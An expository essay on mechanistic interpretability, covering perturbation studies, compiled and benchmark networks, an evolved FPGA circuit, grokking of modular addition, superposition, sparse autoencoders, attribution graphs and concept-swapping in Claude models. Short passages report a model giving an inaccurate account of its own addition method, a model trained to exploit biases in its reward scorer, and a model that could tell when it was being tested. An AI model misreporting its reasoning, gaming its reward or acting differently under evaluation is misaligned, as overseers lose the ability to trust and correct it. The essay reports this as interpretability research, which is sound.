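Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, looked for this kind of mistake in a small network that played *Space Invaders*. The network had 12 inputs and six possible actions. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. When they removed one unit at a time, unit 0 seemed to hardly matter. But when they cut one connection at a time, cutting the connection from unit 0 to itself did the most damage. The network played better without unit 0 than with a faulty version of it.

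To deal with this, they used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a reward among people who earned it together. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it improves the result when the parts are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. If the machine with two pumps scores 100 when it runs and 0 when it does not, the first pump added contributes 100 and the second contributes nothing. Each pump comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 50, whereas removing one pump at a time would have suggested zero for both.

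All but the smallest networks have far too many orders to try, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000. Unit 0 was the most important in the network by this measure. They also found pairs of units where damaging one lowered the score and also damaging the second restored it.

A Shapley value measures how much the pumps matter, but it doesn't show that they move water. After calculating the values, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network to find out what its most important connections did. They traced the largest effects to two units that suppressed themselves and each other.

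### Networks with a known answer

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed making trained networks the standard place to test neuroscientists' methods. These networks resemble brains more than a processor does, and researchers can record or alter any part of them. Such tests have already cast doubt on the popular, long-standing assumption that a neuron's strong preference for one kind of stimulus is a sign of its importance. Several studies of artificial networks found that strong preferences matter much less to performance than expected and are sometimes associated with worse performance.

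Lindsay thinks trained networks have an advantage as a test because nobody knows beforehand what procedure they use. A researcher who already knows the right answer may steer towards it without noticing, as could anyone given a list of 25 signals that included the clock. With an unknown network, the researcher has to use the method to form a hypothesis, predict the result of a new experiment from it, and then run the experiment.

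Other researchers prefer to study networks whose design they already know, and have found ways to build them. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that converts a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions through an operation called attention.

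For example, a program might compute, at each letter of a string, the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. For the string *axbx*, the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each *x* with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention operation in the next layer then averages the marks up to that point. Someone with both the network's weights and its design can check whether a method that starts from the weights recovers the marks and the average.

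However, compiled networks are unusually tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and each quantity has its own place, while in a trained network many quantities may share the same units. A method that fails on a compiled network is probably no good, but success there doesn't guarantee that it will work on a trained one.

For InterpBench, a collection of networks published in 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues set the weights by gradient descent but trained each network to contain a circuit they had chosen. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. The training relies on swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the network is processing *axbx* and somebody replaces the mark on the second letter with the mark from *abbx*, which is 0. The written program would now give a final answer of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Training rewards the network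 for making the same change, and penalises it if swapping activations outside the chosen circuit affects the answer.

In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues included one of these networks, along with several ordinary language models, in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods on two tasks. The first is to find the circuit responsible for a behaviour. The most successful methods estimated each connection's effect on the output or learned which connections could be switched off. The second is to find where a network represents a particular quantity. The best method for this task was trained with examples of that quantity. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that learns to split activations into simpler components without such examples, did no better than the network's raw activations.

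The second result fits Jonas and Kording's remark about adders, because the method that did best had been given something to look for. The benchmark is less conclusive about circuits. Nobody knows the right circuits in the ordinary language models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is disrupted. A circuit could score well and still be a poor account of how the model works.

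### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced an electronic circuit in 1996 by a process somewhat similar to training. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that people can rewire by loading a list of ones and zeros. He wanted the circuit to give one steady output for a 1 kHz tone and a different one for a 10 kHz tone.

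The circuit occupied a block of 100 cells on the chip, and a list of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and what it was connected to. Thompson began with 50 lists. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played the tones and scored the output. According to McDaniel's slides on *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, the best list passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 lists in that generation were offspring of the existing ones, and the best list produced, on average, twice as many offspring as the list ranked in the middle. Each bit had a 0.15 percent chance of changing, so an offspring had 2.7 changes on average.

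Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that after thousands of generations the circuit could tell the tones apart with no clock and no components outside the chip. This is surprising because a cell responds in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. An engineer would normally measure such a long interval by counting clock ticks.

Thompson could read all 1,800 bits, and he had chosen the task, the scoring and the rules of selection himself. He therefore had the complete recipe and configuration of a man-made object, but no one had a design for it. This case counts against the argument that we must already understand neural networks because we build them.

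To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Fixing most of them made no difference. Fixing several others did, although no path of connections led from them to the output. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the chip's power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. When he loaded the same bits into a different part of the chip, the circuit worked less well.

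The 1,800 bits were therefore an incomplete material description. They specified the connections that the chip's manufacturer intended people to use, but left out other physical effects. A conventional designer would have taken care to make those effects irrelevant, but the selection process scored only the output. The stiffness of the Saturn V's oxygen pipes was a similar omission, but when the rocket began to shake, the engineers had a design to compare it with.

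Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then analysed the circuit. They had less access to it than Jonas and Kording had to their simulated processor, because test equipment can reach only a small region of such chips, as Layzell complained in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998). But their circuit did only one thing, so if holding a cell constant disrupted the output, they knew which task the cell helped with.

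Each tone was a series of pulses, which lasted 500 millionths of a second at 1 kHz and 50 millionths at 10 kHz. The circuit therefore only had to tell long pulses from short ones. Thompson and Layzell found that the important cells formed a few linked loops, which were completely inactive during a pulse. Yet within about 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the circuit was behaving differently depending on how long the pulse had lasted. They could explain how activity in the loops turned a tiny initial difference into a steady output, but they could not find what in the silicon had recorded the length of the pulse. They did rule out several candidates, including heat.

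This explanation is incomplete, but it is a design description of most of a circuit that nobody designed. It identifies the parts, what most of them contribute, and what is still unexplained. It also lets us answer some what-if questions, such as what would happen if the tones had the same pulse length but different gaps between pulses, without first identifying the physical effect that does the timing.

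The owner of a neural network should not face quite the same gap. Apart from small differences in rounding, the network's weights give the same results on any computer, and the processor's power supply does not affect how it classifies an image. However, Thompson and Layzell had to explain only a few dozen cells doing one job, while a language model has billions of weights that do a great many jobs.

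## Reverse engineering of trained networks: small models explained in full, large ones in part

The best-understood trained networks do very simple tasks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The network is a transformer with one layer and a little over 200,000 parameters. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the procedures a network follows by studying its parameters and activations.

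The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon gave the right answer for all of these but did badly on the rest, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it fairly suddenly began to get the other pairs right too, which researchers call grokking. By then the network must have been following a procedure that works for every pair, although nobody had programmed one into it.

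### Addition on a circle

A circle can be divided into 113 equal steps, with 0 at the starting point and each number 14 steps further round than the one before. The number 1 is then at step 14, 2 is at step 28, and 9, after a full turn, is at step 13. Two numbers can be added by adding their steps. The number 100 is 1,400 steps round, which is twelve full turns and 44 steps, and 50 is six full turns and 22 steps. The leftover steps add up to 66, which is the position of 37.

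The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. If w is the angle of 14 steps, or 44.6°, then the coordinates of a number a are cos(wa) and sin(wa). In the example, 100 has the coordinates −0.768 and 0.640, and 50 has 0.341 and 0.940. Two formulas from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

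The results are −0.864 and −0.504. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is at the same position as the sum. For 37, the score is (−0.864)² + (−0.504)² = 1.00. For 45, whose coordinates are −0.890 and −0.455, it is 0.769 + 0.229 = 0.998.

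The wrong answer 45 scores nearly as high as 37 because it is eight numbers further on, and eight moves of 14 steps make 112 steps, one short of a full turn. The network separates them by adding up the scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. On the 35-step circle, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

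### How the researchers checked the account

Jonas and Kording's experiments on a microprocessor had shown how easily a pattern in the data can mislead. Nanda and colleagues found the pattern they expected, in which the network's representations of the inputs repeated in waves at a few frequencies, one for each circle. The researchers then altered the network to test whether it depended on these waves.

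Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, presumably because the rest was mostly noise. The researchers also found ten directions in the activations that should carry the sines and cosines of the sum. Without these, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

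For 433 of the 512 units in the network's main layer, a simple formula using the sines and cosines of a single circle closely matched the unit's behaviour. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 433 with values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 percent and the accuracy did not change.

The account has gaps, since the formulas fit the other 79 units less well and don't explain why training settled on these five circles, but it describes the design of nearly the whole network. Nanda and colleagues also used it to study training. They measured how much the network relied on the five circles at each stage, and found that it gradually built the procedure over thousands of passes before its performance on new pairs jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers, but the researchers could not have predicted when it would happen.

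### The clock and the pizza

The procedure above is often called the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer and used the clock, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. It did this multiplication with attention. In the other network, they fixed the attention operation so that it no longer depended on the input. That network could not use attention to multiply the coordinates, and it learned a different procedure.

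A clock face illustrates the alternative. The point halfway between 2 and 4 is in the direction of 3. On a clock, 7 and 11 also add up to 6, and the point halfway between them is in the direction of 9. A straight line through the centre joins 3 and 9, and every pair that adds up to 6 has its halfway point on that line. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the clock face into slices like a pizza. The network can therefore average the two positions and identify the slice that contains the result. This requires an absolute value instead of multiplication, and ordinary units can easily compute one, as in the six-weight network that finds a distance.

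The pizza method can't tell sums apart when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The numbers 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. In general, the pizza's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which falls to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. A network with several circles can make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

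Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. When they removed all but one circle from the second network, it got only 32.8 percent of sums right, failing at particular distances between the inputs. The pizza formula accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. With three circles, the second network got 91.4 percent of sums right, while the ordinary transformer got them all right.

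Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel, and others that used neither procedure. A small change to the architecture could switch a network from one procedure to the other. A researcher who understands one network therefore can't assume that similar networks work the same way, even if they do the same job equally well.

How much the two procedures differ depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract method, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several partial clues. Each circle narrows down the answer without settling it, as the 14-step circle does with 37 and 45. This seems a reasonable way to group the networks, but it leaves out the pizza procedure's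 trouble with opposite numbers, which anyone relying on such a network would want to know about.

A network can also look more complicated than it is. For several years, networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed much messier than those that add, because they appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they looked this way because researchers had analysed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, the second and third powers, you add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. When researchers order the numbers by power instead of by size, they find a few clear frequencies and can see that the network is adding on circles again. To see this in the same weights, they had to supply the mathematics themselves.

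### Explanations inside a network

The clock procedure would correctly predict every answer the pizza network gives to ordinary sums, but the network computes those answers differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations at each layer.

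This distinction assumes that there is something in the network for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Explanatory View Hypothesis. In their view, a network that copes with new inputs must have picked up some of the structure in its training data, and its internal steps then amount to an implicit explanation of its answers, which researchers can extract. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four criteria:

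- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network itself, as opposed to the product built around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that are really present in the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it says step by step how one state leads to the next.
- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show that it is wrong.

The clock account meets all four. An exact copy of the network would match its activations perfectly but explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule out such copies by requiring an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. This requirement is close to the distinction between a material description and a design description.

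Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the whole field depends on a further conjecture, that people can understand the procedures successful networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The modular-addition networks support it, but only for a task people already had a short rule for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks may have memorised answers or may rely on unreliable shortcuts.

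### Why single units seldom have one meaning

In the modular-addition network, most units each belong to only one circle. Units in larger networks are usually harder to interpret because the same unit may respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

The most common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose it has only two numbers to record whether a photograph shows a cat, a car or a tree. It could use (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a tree. Drawn as arrows, these are 120° apart. To check for a car, a later unit multiplies the two numbers by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. A car gives about 1. A cat or a tree gives about −0.5, which becomes zero under the usual rule of replacing negative results with zero.

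Two numbers can therefore represent three features without confusion, as long as only one feature appears at a time. If a photograph shows both a cat and a car, the numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature registers at only half strength. Being able to represent an extra feature is worth this loss if the features rarely occur together. But the first number can't be interpreted on its own, because it helps represent all three features.

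*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that learn arrangements of this kind. It also pointed to real networks in which some units have one clear meaning and others have several, as the theory predicts. The researchers thought superposition probably occurs in larger networks, but were much less sure that the neat geometry does.

### The search for better parts

If features are directions that involve many units, researchers need a way to find those directions. For this they train an extra network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. In the photograph example, it would ideally learn three directions and use one or two for each picture. Researchers then look at the inputs whose activations use a given direction and try to work out what it stands for.

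According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, many of these sparse features come much closer to having one meaning than single units do, and altering some of them changes the model's behavior. But training the autoencoder to use few directions doesn't guarantee that the network uses those same directions. In the benchmark described earlier, sparse autoencoders were no better than raw activations for finding a known quantity.

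A list of features, like a list of a rocket's parts, also doesn't show how the items connect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tried to find these connections in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second model to imitate the hard-to-read layers of a language model using sparse features. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph. The graph covers only one prompt and describes the second model, so the researchers have to check in the original model that suppressing a feature has the effect the graph implies.

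Parameter decomposition tries to write a network's weights, rather than its activations, as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. The six-weight network that finds the distance between two inputs splits into two such pieces, each consisting of the weights into and out of one unit. The first unit's piece produces the entire output when the first input is larger, and the second unit's piece does so when the second input is larger. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is one recent attempt to do something similar in networks too large to split by hand. A successful decomposition would explain how a network handles every input, whereas an attribution graph explains a single run. But nobody seems to have found a generally accepted way to divide the weights of an ordinary language model into readable pieces.

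### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

In 2025 Anthropic published results from applying attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial language models. The researchers found that when the model was asked for the sum of 36 and 59, it worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95.

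When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The graph showed no such procedure. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately learned to add. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that people also sometimes invent explanations of their own mental processes. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about that method, and this one would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's second criterion because the carried 1 does not exist in the model.

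Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from these successes. Even those graphs showed only part of what happened inside the model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of the work on the Alignment Forum, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

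### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers can also train a network so that its parts are less tangled to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks, both in these models and in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller on average.

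The researchers found that a circuit could do its task with the rest of the network removed, and that performance on the task collapsed when they removed only the circuit. The second result shows that the network had no other set of parts able to do the same job.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models each have a meaning of their own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. If this holds up, the common claim that each weight contributes to many concepts is true of normally trained networks, but not necessarily of every network that learns from data.

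The sparse models are much less capable than commercial ones, however, and a company that wants to understand the model it sells can't simply replace it with a sparse one. The OpenAI team also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. A researcher might then study a behaviour in the sparse model and use what she learned to alter the ordinary one. This depends on the two models doing the task in the same way, which needs checking because networks can learn different methods for the same task, as the clock and the pizza show.

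### Reading and swapping concepts in 2026

The most impressive evidence about large models so far comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they asked which words the model would become more likely to produce, immediately or later, if the activations at some layer changed slightly. Averaging the answers over a thousand prompts gave them a direction in the activations for each word in the vocabulary. They could use these directions to see which words the model was disposed to say and to replace one concept with another.

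In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for it was strongly present in the middle layers. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6.

In 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model does seem to have used the animal to find the number, because swapping the animals worked earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17 percent of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction had simply contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

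Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether different parts of the model use the same representation. The same kind of swap, from "France" to "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right answer for the new concept 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. It worked best with countries and badly with numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept was only faintly present.

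They also watched Opus 4.5 calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and then the answer, 49, became prominent in successively deeper layers.

These directions account for at most about 10 percent of the variation in the activations, and much of the model's behavior seems not to depend on them. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The parts of the network that produce Spanish grammar were evidently using a different representation of the language.

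Nanda, in the same collection of commentaries, found the evidence for this kind of working memory persuasive. His team repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with partial success. The arithmetic and planned-rhyme tests failed, which he thought might be because his team made mistakes or the model was weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results were not good evidence of two-step reasoning in Qwen. Anthropic invited the commentaries and gave Nanda an early draft, but the commentaries are still useful outside checks.

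Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues' method finds the variables. It can show that 21 is followed by 42, but not how the network doubles a number. The attribution graph for Haiku's sum of 36 and 59 showed more of the procedure, but only for a single prompt.

### The four tests applied

Researchers can pass all four tests of understanding for at least most of the modular-addition network. They can answer what-if questions, such as what would happen if the network had only its 14-step circle. For inputs 100 and 50, the highest-scoring wrong answers would then be 29 and 45, eight on either side of the correct answer, 37. They can also locate faults. If a network of this kind made mistakes only when its inputs were on nearly opposite sides of a circle, they would know to check whether it was using the pizza algorithm with too few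 circles. They have also replaced 433 of the network's units with formulas.

For the fourth test, they could build a variant without any training. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of a single base modulo 113, so multiplying these numbers modulo 113 is equivalent to adding their exponents modulo 112. Someone could take a network that adds modulo 112, relabel its inputs and outputs, and know in advance that it will multiply modulo 113. Compilers such as Tracr, which turn programs into weights, show that people can also write a network from a design.

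For large language models, researchers have had the most success predicting what would happen if something were changed. Gurnee and colleagues predicted how swapping a concept would change the model's answer, and they were right in most trials of one kind and fewer than half of another. We would not say an engineer understood a valve if they were wrong about it this often, but these predictions are far better than guesses, and the researchers can partly tell beforehand which will fail.

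The evidence on locating faults is weaker. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored it, and the words "reward" and "bias" stood out in its activations. This impressed Nanda because many researchers had taken a while to discover the behaviour by other means. He expects the method to be good for suggesting possible faults but less good for confirming them, with many false alarms. He also warns that models deliberately trained to have a fault may be easier to diagnose than models whose faults arise unintentionally.

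Researchers have hardly begun to replace parts of trained networks. The imitation layers behind an attribution graph are rough substitutes, but they only approximate the original layers, whose function nobody knows completely enough to specify. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes a part's input but leaves the part itself unchanged.

One experiment comes close to deliberately building a variant of a model. If a model reasons with concepts it is disposed to mention, training it to mention ethical principles when interrupted should also change its behaviour when it is not interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tried this, and the model's behaviour improved as they had predicted. Removing the new concepts from its activations mostly reversed the improvement. Nanda liked the experiment but thought several other theories could have led to the same idea. The researchers also used ordinary gradient descent,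 so they knew roughly what they had added to the model but not where in the network all of it was stored.

### Whether complete explanations are a sensible aim

In a May 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the field's goal is probably impossible. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, they wrote, and researchers hope to reduce them to something a person can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte, which would be about a billion times shorter. If that were possible, somebody could presumably build a far simpler model to do the same job.

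The modular-addition network supports this argument. Its procedure fits into a few lines, and a programmer can do its job with one line of code. So far, researchers have fully explained networks only where a simple rule was available. Hinton said in an interview that the essay quotes that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

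But requiring a description to fit in a paragraph is too strict. The Saturn V's specifications would not fit in one either, yet its engineers could divide them among many people. A language model might have a description that could be divided in the same way, running to millions of pages. Whether such a description exists, and whether anyone could find it, are partly mathematical questions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short description leaves out rare cases, and these are often where a system becomes dangerous. Researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

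The essay also lists earlier methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affect a network's output, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent".

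That verdict looks too harsh now that researchers have found much smaller circuits in sparse models and changed a large model's answers by swapping a concept. But the second result fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation to start from patterns across many units instead of from single units and circuits, because Gurnee and colleagues' directions are such patterns. The result is evidence that people can learn a good deal about the inside of a large model, but it does little to show that anyone will be able to explain such a model circuit by circuit.

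Some of the field's leaders have lowered their aims too. According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is "probably dead", because he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announced that his team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The team now measures its progress using practical tasks that stand in for those problems.

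Nanda argues mostly from what has worked. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described Anthropic's attempt to deal with a model that could tell when people were testing it. Adding a simple direction to the activations had worked better than more complicated methods. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect something in a network's activations, such as a harmful request. Nanda wants a collection of such methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

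This is a respectable engineering approach, much like Durand and Lesley's propeller tests, and it doesn't mean Nanda's team has stopped looking inside networks. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging the field's tools by their effect on a chosen measure. A good score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since a probe that catches every harmful request in its tests may still miss one worded in a way nobody has tried.

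## Mathematical results: whether a trained network has a short description and whether it can be found

Lillicrap and Kording give a general reason to doubt that anyone will find a short description of a very capable network. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but they say a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to reduce Go to a few rules in instruction books, with little success. Any small set of rules helps a beginner, but learning the rules left out would still improve the player's game a great deal. A network that plays Go well should therefore be about as complicated as Go.

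The argument seems stronger for networks that store facts about the world. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle, so a person or a network has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. They argue that if the world can't be compressed, neither can a system that contains a lot of information about it.

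They also argue that the success of short descriptions for gases gives no reason to expect one for a trained network. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, ignoring the individual atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. In a trained network, each unit may be different, and the weights reflect the whole of its training.

The weakest part of the argument is its use of the number of possible games. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable Go games (800 moves with 100 options each), and say that a rule that only halves this number is useless. Halving it does leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷ games, but a rule that halves the options at every move leaves 50⁸⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁵⁹. Good rules apply in many positions, as the three rules for tic-tac-toe must, so the number of games is a poor guide to how many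 rules a player needs.

A large store of facts also needn't make a system hard to understand. Anyone can understand how an encyclopedia works without knowing what it says about balloons. If a network has a fairly simple way of looking things up, a design description could explain the lookup and leave the facts in a list. As Lillicrap and Kording point out, such a description couldn't do the network's job, because it would leave out the facts, but it could still explain how the network works. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether networks keep their facts and procedures separate. Anthropic's swap of "France" for "China" changed a model's answers to several different questions, which is some evidence that networks partly do.

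### A short program that explains nothing

Mathematicians measure how far something can be compressed by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, which they call its Kolmogorov complexity. Some trained networks are very compressible by this measure. The modular-addition network's parameters take up about 800 kilobytes at four bytes each. A program of a few kilobytes, plus standard software, could print exactly the same parameters. It would generate the number pairs, use a recorded random seed to pick the same training pairs and starting weights, and repeat the training. (It would also have to do the arithmetic in the same order, because tiny rounding differences can grow.)

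A Go network can have a short description in this sense. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned only from games against itself, so the rules of Go, the training procedure and the random seeds are enough to determine its weights. This description does not explain why the network rates one move above another.

An even shorter program plays Go perfectly. It follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The program fits on a page, but no computer could finish calculating the first move. Players still lack a short set of instructions for perfect play that anyone can use.

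Language models are different because their training text usually takes up more storage than their weights, so a program that repeated the training would be longer than a list of the weights. Some other program might be shorter, but no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and failing to find a shorter program does not prove that none exists.

The program that reprints the modular-addition network describes where the weights came from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to show step by step how one state of the network leads to the next, which this program does not do. Someone who had only the program would have to run the training and then the experiment to find out what the network would do without its 14-step circle. A description can therefore be complete and very short and still fail all the tests of understanding.

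### The Corolla and the combustion engine

Lillicrap and Kording say that, at least so far, they wouldn't call an understanding meaningful unless it was compact. They leave open that people or other intelligent beings may find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description.

Some researchers hope to make AI safe by describing every part of a network and checking that each looks harmless. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq, who works on interpretability, notes that they often speak of a trade-off between how complete an explanation is and how long it is. He thinks this worry comes too early. He compares the field to somebody faced with a Toyota Corolla. For now he wants "a basic understanding of combustion engines", rather than a description of every plate and cable or a debate about how detailed the blueprint should be.

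One of the researchers behind *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) replied that length matters, but that people were measuring the length of the wrong thing. The longest possible account of a network is a record of every calculation it makes on every example in its training data, which is much longer than a list of its weights. Understanding comes from shortening that record. For the car, the equivalent is a frame-by-frame account of everything that moves. A 17th-century scholar could follow such an account if told that a spark jumps between two pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands, but he could never hold it all in his head.

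The two positions are closer than they look. In an engine running at 3,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder draws in fuel and air, compresses them, burns them and pushes out the exhaust 90,000 times an hour. One explanation of this cycle covers every repetition. It greatly shortens the account of what the engine does but not the parts list, and this is the kind of explanation Bushnaq is asking for.

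The reply also helps explain what is wrong with the program that retrains a network. The program is short, but using it to show how the network behaves would require carrying out every step of the training and then every step of every test. The whole argument, with its calculations written out, should be short.

### Better explanations, shorter proofs

Gross and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They set out to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right, and counted how many calculations the proof needed. Jason Gross came to interpretability from software verification, where he had helped verify encryption code for secure websites, according to AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025).

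The experiment used 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The networks find the largest number by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the inputs are 50, 49, 20 and 10, the 50 gets about 77 percent of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the network answers 50. If the inputs are one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only 53 percent, which is still just enough for the network to answer 50.

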